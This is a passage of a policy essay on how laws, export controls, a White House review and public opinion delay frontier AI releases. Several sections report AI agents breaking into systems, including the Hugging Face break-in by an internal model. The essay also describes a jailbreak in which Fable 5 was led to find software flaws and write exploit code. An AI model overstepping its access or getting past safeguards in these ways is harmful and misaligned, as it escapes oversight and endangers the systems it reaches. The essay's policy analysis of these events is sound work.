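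The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good examples from the leading companies are enough. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi accepts that this happens but points out that Anthropic also has to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to go faster. If its best practices are still inadequate, Anthropic will have sped up AI development without making it safe.

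Some people inside the companies want to go further. In November, according to Exame, staff at both were debating whether to keep future models in the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers could reliably control them. Neither company has adopted such a rule. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins".

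January will be a better test than anything so far. If OpenAI releases a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still isn't satisfied with its own security, Amodei will have to choose between extending the delay, as he promised, and catching up.

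## Whether legislation delays or limits deployment

A law could spare Amodei that choice by making his rivals wait too. He has asked for such a law, and Acemoglu and Lensman's case for holding back the most dangerous industries also relies on a mandatory rule. But as of 4 December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state required developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The laws written for advanced AI mostly require companies to publish and report. Where agents have reached customers late, competition and data protection laws are the more likely cause.

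### Which rules can hold up a release

| Kind of rule | Example | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, from December 2026 | Removes one use but can leave the product on sale |
| Prior approval | US approval of some medical devices | Delays release until an authority agrees |
| Publishing and reporting | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Mostly informs |
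| Audit | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Informs, unless release depends on passing |
| Human oversight | California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone | Slows each use, not the release |
| Power to suspend | European Commission's powers over general-purpose models | Can end a deployment that has begun |

Only a prior-approval requirement makes a developer wait for permission to release a finished, harmless product. A duty to publish test results before launch can cause a short delay while the developer writes the report, but the developer may then release the model whatever the results. The duty could still affect deployment indirectly, because it gives companies a reason to fix faults before they have to publish bad results.

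Oversight rules change how customers use a system. Under California's ban, an employer can still have an agent compare workers' records and recommend a dismissal, as long as a person makes the decision. The employer saves less money than with a fully automatic process, but a wrongful dismissal is less likely if that person can overrule the agent.

Governments can also ban a product after its harms become visible. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily banned an image-generating assistant on a major social platform because people used it to make sexualised deepfakes, according to Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026). The same kind of ban could apply to a planning system, although this assistant was not one.

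### The EU AI Act and the duties it postponed

The EU's AI Act covers agents according to the work they do and the models they run on, rather than as a separate category. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan generally counts as "high-risk". Its developer will have to manage its risks, keep records and design it so that people can oversee it. For most high-risk uses, the developer checks its own compliance and doesn't need outside approval before releasing the agent.

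Those duties have not started. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect that month, had postponed them. The start date for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

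One reason for the delay was that the authorities weren't ready. The European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, had missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses are high-risk. Without that guidance, a cautious company might hold back a harmless agent, while a less cautious company might release a dangerous one. But the postponement also lets European offices adopt agents for more than a year before the duties designed for their riskiest uses apply.

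The rules on general-purpose models are already in force. Third Way, an American think tank, explains that the strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that the Commission can add models trained with fewer because of their capabilities. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. It also supervises agents built by the same company as the underlying model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office would therefore supervise Claude Code, while a national authority would usually supervise an agent that a bank built on another company's model.

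Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models*). In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could also withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would be a much stronger restraint than any power the American state laws provide. But a company does not have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so the Commission has to find a problem and act on it.

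So far the AI Office has only requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, some to developers of the most advanced models and others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents, after judging the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

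On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. There is no public record of the Commission fining a developer under these powers or recalling a model.

If the proceedings begin in January, that will be about six months after the Hugging Face break-in. Since the break-in, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few people, it will struggle to keep up with developers that release a new model every couple of months.

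### What the American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Both cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of the heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliated companies. The National Law Review sets out the New York rules, and its guide to California's act (2026) gives the equivalent terms:

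| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model | Publish a report on the model |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Large developers' internal use | Send a risk summary every three months | Send a risk summary every quarter |
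| Highest penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York requires them to register with the state by 1 January and can charge them $1,000 a day for certain filing failures. Neither act lets members of the public sue a company for breaking these rules.

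Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and also requires outside audits. The act takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade publication, but the first annual audits are due in 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. A company that releases a model in 2027 will therefore have to follow the rules before the audits begin.

Supporters of these laws don't claim that they stop releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

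The evidence will be limited if companies don't have to report much. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and sets a high threshold for reportable incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold that would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

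The safety frameworks could delay a release more than the reports could. New York can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a developer that has promised not to deploy a model above some level of danger without certain safeguards risks a fine if it breaks that promise. But it can change the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

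SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing models. Neither company is known to have blamed a state law for any of its delays, and California is not known to have penalised any developer under SB 53.

### A fine measured in minutes

OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, that would be about $1.05 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

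A company deciding whether to delay a model would weigh the fine against only the sales it would lose by waiting. Suppose a new model would add a tenth to OpenAI's revenue, or about $9.6 million a day. A $3 million fine would equal less than eight hours of those extra sales. Even if running costs took two thirds of the added revenue, the fine would equal less than one day of what remained. The largest EU fine would equal about 110 days of the extra sales, before running costs.

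If the company thought it had a 10 per cent chance of receiving that EU fine, it would accept a delay of about 11 days to avoid it. The EU's penalties are therefore large enough to justify a meaningful delay if enforcement is likely, while the state penalties are too small even if enforcement is certain.

Beyond any fine, a public finding that a developer ignored its own safety framework could put off customers and help people who sue it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over attacks by its agents, and a company facing such cases has more to lose than the $1 million fine. But those losses depend on how courts and customers respond, and the state laws add to them mainly by producing evidence.

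### Proposals with the power to stop a system

California may go further. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In September 2026, after that summer's break-ins, he asked experts to reconsider both ideas. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that their recommendations, published on 18 November, include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

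The experts would let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. They would cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours. They also want the state to license auditors, and they suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), since an auditor hired by a developer wants to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

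How much these measures would delay deployment depends on details the legislature has not yet settled. An emergency shutdown measure would not change when a model is released. Compulsory testing would be a form of prior approval if a company could not release a model that failed. None of these measures is law, and legislators could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December.

California is moving faster to set up a system for audits. In September it enacted SB 813, on organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, on a register of auditors. The state must publish its criteria for the verifiers by May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

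Tam reports that members of both parties in Congress have proposed mandatory audits, evaluations before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. A federal requirement to evaluate systems before deployment could delay every leading developer at once, while a state law can delay only companies with some connection to that state. As of late November, none of these proposals had passed.

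### Agents that reached Europe late

The best evidence that law affects deployment comes from products that companies sell elsewhere but hold back in Europe. In July 2026 Google extended Gemini Spark, an agent that uses a customer's browser and saved passwords to run errands, to more than 160 countries. It left out the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Google gave no reason, according to *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026).

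Apple withheld most of the EU release of its new version of Siri. It blamed EU demands under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, that rival assistants get the same access to its devices. The European Commission rejected all of Apple's proposals, including one to phase in the access over 18 months. Apple also held the new Siri back in China while it "works through regulatory requirements", as ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports.

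In September, OpenAI launched dots, an agent that works on its own virtual computer and can book restaurants, order groceries and draft emails. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK got it only when OpenAI widened access in early December (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026); Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026)). Reports of the launch don't explain this delay of two to three months, which is longer than the seven weeks for which OpenAI postponed its newest model over safety.

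The AI Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland, so it can't by itself explain why Google and OpenAI left them out. Both have data protection laws similar to the EU's, which matter for an agent that reads a customer's email and remembers preferences. In July 2026, Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research that links such laws to delays. Siri did reach the UK, which fits Apple's explanation that the obstacle was the EU's competition law.

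Companies also launch in some countries first for reasons unrelated to law, such as language or a shortage of computing power. These could explain OpenAI's delay, but they don't easily explain why Google could serve 160 countries and not Switzerland. Apple has a further motive to blame the law because it is trying to get the access rules changed. Siri is the clearest case of a law delaying an assistant, though Apple could have launched it by accepting the rule.

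Some laws have changed products without keeping them off the market. Constantin's *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* notes that since August 2026, EU rules have required agents that phone businesses to say they are not human. Instinct raised its billion dollars after the rule took effect, so the rule did not deter its investors.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, had a stronger effect. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents as the rules approached. These features were for conversation and companionship, so their removal is weak evidence about agents that write software. It is still a case of large companies withdrawing a popular kind of product because of a specific law, and the American evidence has few such cases.

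Investigations have had less visible results. An official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. No company is known to have delayed a release because of the inquiry.

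### Use inside the company

Most of these laws apply when a company offers a model to others, but the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use. Lawyers told reporters that the Commission has no authority over testing because the AI Act exempts research. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the law covers an internal system only after its safeguards have failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader reading, in which the break-ins themselves could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

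The objection is weaker against the American laws, because both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of internal use. New York currently requires a summary of these risks within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If a company starts using a new model internally on 2 January 2027, its summary is due by 30 April, and in those almost four months the model could help to build its successor. The company would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours, but it may use the model without reporting anything in advance.

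A state can learn from these reports that a dangerous system is in use, but the reports don't prevent the company from using it. They therefore barely restrict the most valuable form of deployment for an AI laboratory, which is using AI to build better AI. California's proposals would change this by extending independent testing to training and development, and could limit how much a company uses AI in this way.

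The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build advanced AI, as governments do with banks and insurers, instead of particular models or uses. Such a rule would apply to what a company does with a model before it goes on sale. It would also need less revision as training methods change, whereas a limit based on computing power soon goes out of date.

### Who can afford to comply

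The state laws exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties, which avoids much of the disadvantage that a flat compliance cost creates for small firms. A start-up with $10 million in revenue does not have to publish a safety framework and is unlikely to train a model large enough for any of the rules to apply. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $5 million compliance programme would cost 1 per cent of revenue.

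The exemptions do not remove all compliance costs. A small company that modifies someone else's large model may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether it has become a frontier developer, because further training can count towards the computing threshold. Companies that do business in several states will also have to meet different deadlines for reporting the same incident.

The EU's fines could weigh more heavily on smaller firms. The €15 million limit is higher than 3 per cent of sales for any company that sells less than €500 million a year. For a company with annual sales of €10 million, the maximum fine is more than a full year's sales. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but a small developer's investors may not want to rely on that.

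Competition law has the opposite effect. The access rules that Apple objects to would help smaller developers put their assistants on its devices, and Google has to give rival assistants similar access on Android phones. These rules have delayed Apple's products, and possibly Google's. They could therefore reduce the number of agents in Europe for a while but increase it later as competitors gain access.

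## Whether state control holds systems back or pushes them into use

The new American statutes rarely delay a release, but the government has older powers that can stop one quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and both went offline worldwide the same evening. In February another part of the government had tried to make Anthropic give the armed forces freer use of its models.

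Export controls shrink an AI developer's market, and a state review before release delays its sales. Exclusion from government purchasing takes away one very large customer. Under public ownership or direction, officials decide whether to build a system, hold it back or use it. They may value things a company would ignore, such as military advantage, so they can also deploy systems that no company would have chosen to deploy.

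### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who got round Fable 5's safeguards might gain the same abilities.

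Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way round some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. After the government learned of the report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

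Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a congressional committee that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

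Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and unlocked nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In later tests, it found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so it argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

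These tests come from the company with the most to gain from a favourable result. They also cover only the examples in Amazon's report, and the technique might have unlocked more. But the government's case has a weakness too. Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models, and according to Anthropic, researchers there tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

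### Who got access back first

Access returned in stages:

| Dates in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 (more safeguards) | Customers with Mythos 5 (fewer safeguards) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public worldwide | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Selected US organisations |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Selected US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

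On 26 June, Commerce sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. The government was choosing between users, and it began with organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. If it had worried only about what a model could do, it would have had more reason to restore Fable 5, which has more safeguards. Starting with these organisations is sensible if they use the model to repair their systems before attackers get a similar one.

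Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

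### A fast order on weak legal ground

The letter cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence, because its product might otherwise reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that nobody had previously used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export.

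Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that last point. A customer in Canada who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But in a similar case, the export rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to its source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain".

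A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which removed most of what the customer was challenging. The department has used this power once and still has it, because opponents have had little chance to test it in court.

The order shows how fast a state can act. Commerce took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, while the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings over the July break-ins by early December. If a model really can help attackers break into power grids, a response that takes months is useless, because nobody can take back what the attackers have already learned.

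But Commerce was fast partly because it skipped steps that might have caught a mistake. Kessler said that such letters, unlike licence decisions, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence first. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. An emergency order that expired after a week unless officials justified it in writing would keep most of the speed. In June, that rule would have forced the government either to justify the shutdown in writing or to end it 12 days sooner.

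Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited it. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a firm that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. A careful developer that publishes frank warnings about its model gives officials grounds to restrict it, while a less candid rival with a similar model may escape attention.

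### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to select. The public may have to wait longer. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

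On 21 May, Trump refused to sign an earlier draft of the executive order. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final version scaled back and says Trump's adviser David Sacks reportedly objected to the draft. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the Democratic congressman Don Beyer complained that companies could still release powerful models.

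The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways voluntary review can fail: a major developer may refuse to take part, the tests may cover too few models, or 30 days may be too short to find the danger. It also warns that government computers holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers. The order focuses on cyber security and critical infrastructure, so a planner that is poor at hacking but dangerous in some other way might never qualify for review.

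Critics on the other side think the review is compulsory in practice. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or say who had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read it while open-source developers had mostly been left out, and that groups on the left and right wanted it published. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered.

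The critics' best evidence is a remark by Kessler. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. According to DW, the government had also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access when they plan a release.

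A rough calculation shows when the threat would work. A full review delays sales by 30 days, while the June order stopped them for about 19. If a day of shutdown costs no more than a day of delay, a developer does better to skip the review, even if it is certain to receive such an order. But a sudden shutdown may cost more per day because it strands customers who rely on the model. If it costs four times as much, the order is equivalent to 76 days of delay, and the developer should accept the review if it thinks the chance of an order is above 39 per cent. For a 10-day review, that threshold falls to 13 per cent.

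This assumes that a reviewed model is safe from a later order, which is doubtful. Anthropic worked with the US government and others for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and still received the letter three days after it. With an ordinary licence, a company would at least know what it had to prove and have some assurance once it had done so. A secret framework backed by the threat of a letter can delay a company as licensing does without giving it that certainty, and a small developer that has never seen the framework is in the weakest position.

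### An accord without penalties

In late September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to police themselves. No law enforces the accord, but Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. By the end of the year, each is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then (White House statement, in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). On this schedule,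 the auditors should start more than a year before the first audits under Illinois law. But none of the commitments announced that day requires a company to withhold a model that fails.

In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), so the report is due around the start of February. The force's stated purposes are to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which indicates that he would favour keeping the lead if the report finds that the two aims conflict.

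### The Pentagon as a customer

Governments also want planning systems for themselves. The executive order that set up the review directs officials to help government agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Three days later, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The memorandum also requires those systems to be reliable and controllable, the Congressional Research Service notes, but its main purpose is to speed up their use.

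The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far a government may go to get a system on its own terms. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which can kill without a person's decision. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed compelling the company to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

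Days later, on 27 February, the government did almost the opposite when Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label earlier governments had kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) recounts these events.

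Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second legal provision, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that provision by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work, and that the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

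As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, although other federal agencies can still buy it. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the company was considering a further challenge.

The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, equal to about 26 hours of revenue at the company's pace in the third quarter of 2026. The instruction to contractors was a much larger threat, because many of them are also ordinary business customers. A smaller developer that depended on military work might have given in.

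The ban did little to keep planning systems out of military use. The Pentagon was still using Claude in March to support its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was so deeply embedded in military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, which cites The Washington Post. The Pentagon can also turn to any developer that accepts its terms. The government imposed this ban on a company that had limited a dangerous use of its system, whereas refusing to buy unsafe systems could encourage caution.

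### Should the state own the most dangerous systems?

Some people want the state to own or direct the most advanced AI. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop human-level general AI before China does. The commission wanted to speed up development, but others might favour state ownership or direction as a way to hold systems back.

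The first argument for state custody is that a state that answers to the public should take into account far more of the harm to others than a company would. It can also guard a model against foreign spies better than most companies can, and it doesn't have to sell access to pay off hundreds of billions of dollars owed for computers. A single public programme would also end the race between domestic companies.

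State control may, however, only shift the race from companies to governments. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows its own capability or its rivals', safety depends on the teams' enmity multiplied by their number. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 have a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Two national programmes with an enmity of 1 have the same chance, because 0.4 × 5 and 1 × 2 are both 2. Merging the companies into national programmes reduces the risk only if hostility between the two governments does not cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

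A state may also ignore harm to foreigners, and it has uses for AI that a company does not. In the Pentagon dispute, Claude's private owner refused to allow autonomous weapons. If the government had owned Claude, the only limits would have been the law and the government's own policy. Under state custody, the government would also judge the safety of a system it wants to use, a conflict that drug regulators avoid because they don't sell drugs.

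Tech Policy Press describes a wider conflict between people who want to manage risk by controlling access to advanced AI and those who favour spreading it through market competition. The case for state custody is strongest for a narrow class of systems, such as a model that can design biological weapons, where one leak could be catastrophic and few people have a legitimate need for access. It is much weaker for a product like Claude Code, because a government monopoly would deprive millions of people of a useful tool and give officials great power over them. Even for the narrow class, state custody would need independent inspectors and legislators who could see the classified results.

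### Rivalry with China

When Trump rejected the first draft of the executive order, he said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of" the American lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). He has since resisted tighter regulation, partly because a slowdown could help Chinese companies. In the deployment formula, fear of a rival state lowers W for a whole country, just as fear of a competitor lowers it for a company.

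Clayton adds that being first would put America in a better position to deal with AI's risks. This is plausible for attacks by other countries, since a state with better AI can find and repair its own weaknesses sooner. It is less plausible for a system that its own makers can't control. If such a system would cause a disaster whoever built it, being first would not prevent the disaster.

Rivalry with China weakens some restraints more than others. A government that rejects a general pause because it seems to help China may readily use export controls, which seem to hurt it. The June order suggests that even export controls can fail to work as intended. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who thought it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade many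 Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home. And if Kimi K2.7 can find the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests suggest, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not keep that particular skill from China.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These arrangements cover warnings and continued talks but do not limit what either country may build or release. An incident channel cannot give either government the proof that Grace's game requires, that the other is holding back, but it could give both the same evidence of accidents.

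### Delay, or a different set of users

The June order was meant to restrict who could use two models, and it became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality. If a company made 40 per cent of its sales to foreigners, a ban on foreign users would cost it only those sales if it could check nationality, but all of its sales if it couldn't. Companies now have a reason to build such checks, and a future order may then leave American customers unaffected. As compliance improved, the same legal power would restrain deployment in the United States less.

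Limiting access can still reduce harm if the first users prepare for the wider release. On 2 December, three US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies expect such capabilities to spread to criminals and hostile states, so they called for faster repairs, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

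How much a head start helps depends on how fast defenders repair flaws. If they repair 5 per cent of the remaining flaws in their systems each day, 21 per cent will be left after 30 days. If they repair 1 per cent a day, 74 per cent will be left when attackers can get the model on day 31. A fixed 30-day review therefore suits software that updates itself much better than it suits a rural hospital's old equipment.

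Neither the review nor the accord prevents a developer from using a model internally while officials or auditors examine it. The export order did restrict internal use, but only by Anthropic's foreign employees, and it applied whatever they were using the model for. It would have stopped a Canadian employee from using Mythos 5 to test the safeguards but let an American engineer keep using it to help build its successor.

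## Whether public opposition and ethical objections can stop a profitable technology

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, although the Trump administration has resisted a slowdown. In an Associated Press-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

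People who disapprove of AI can act on their disapproval. Customers can stop buying, employees can refuse to build a system, unions can bargain over its use, investors can withhold money, and voters can elect people who promise new laws.

### Wanting less AI and using more

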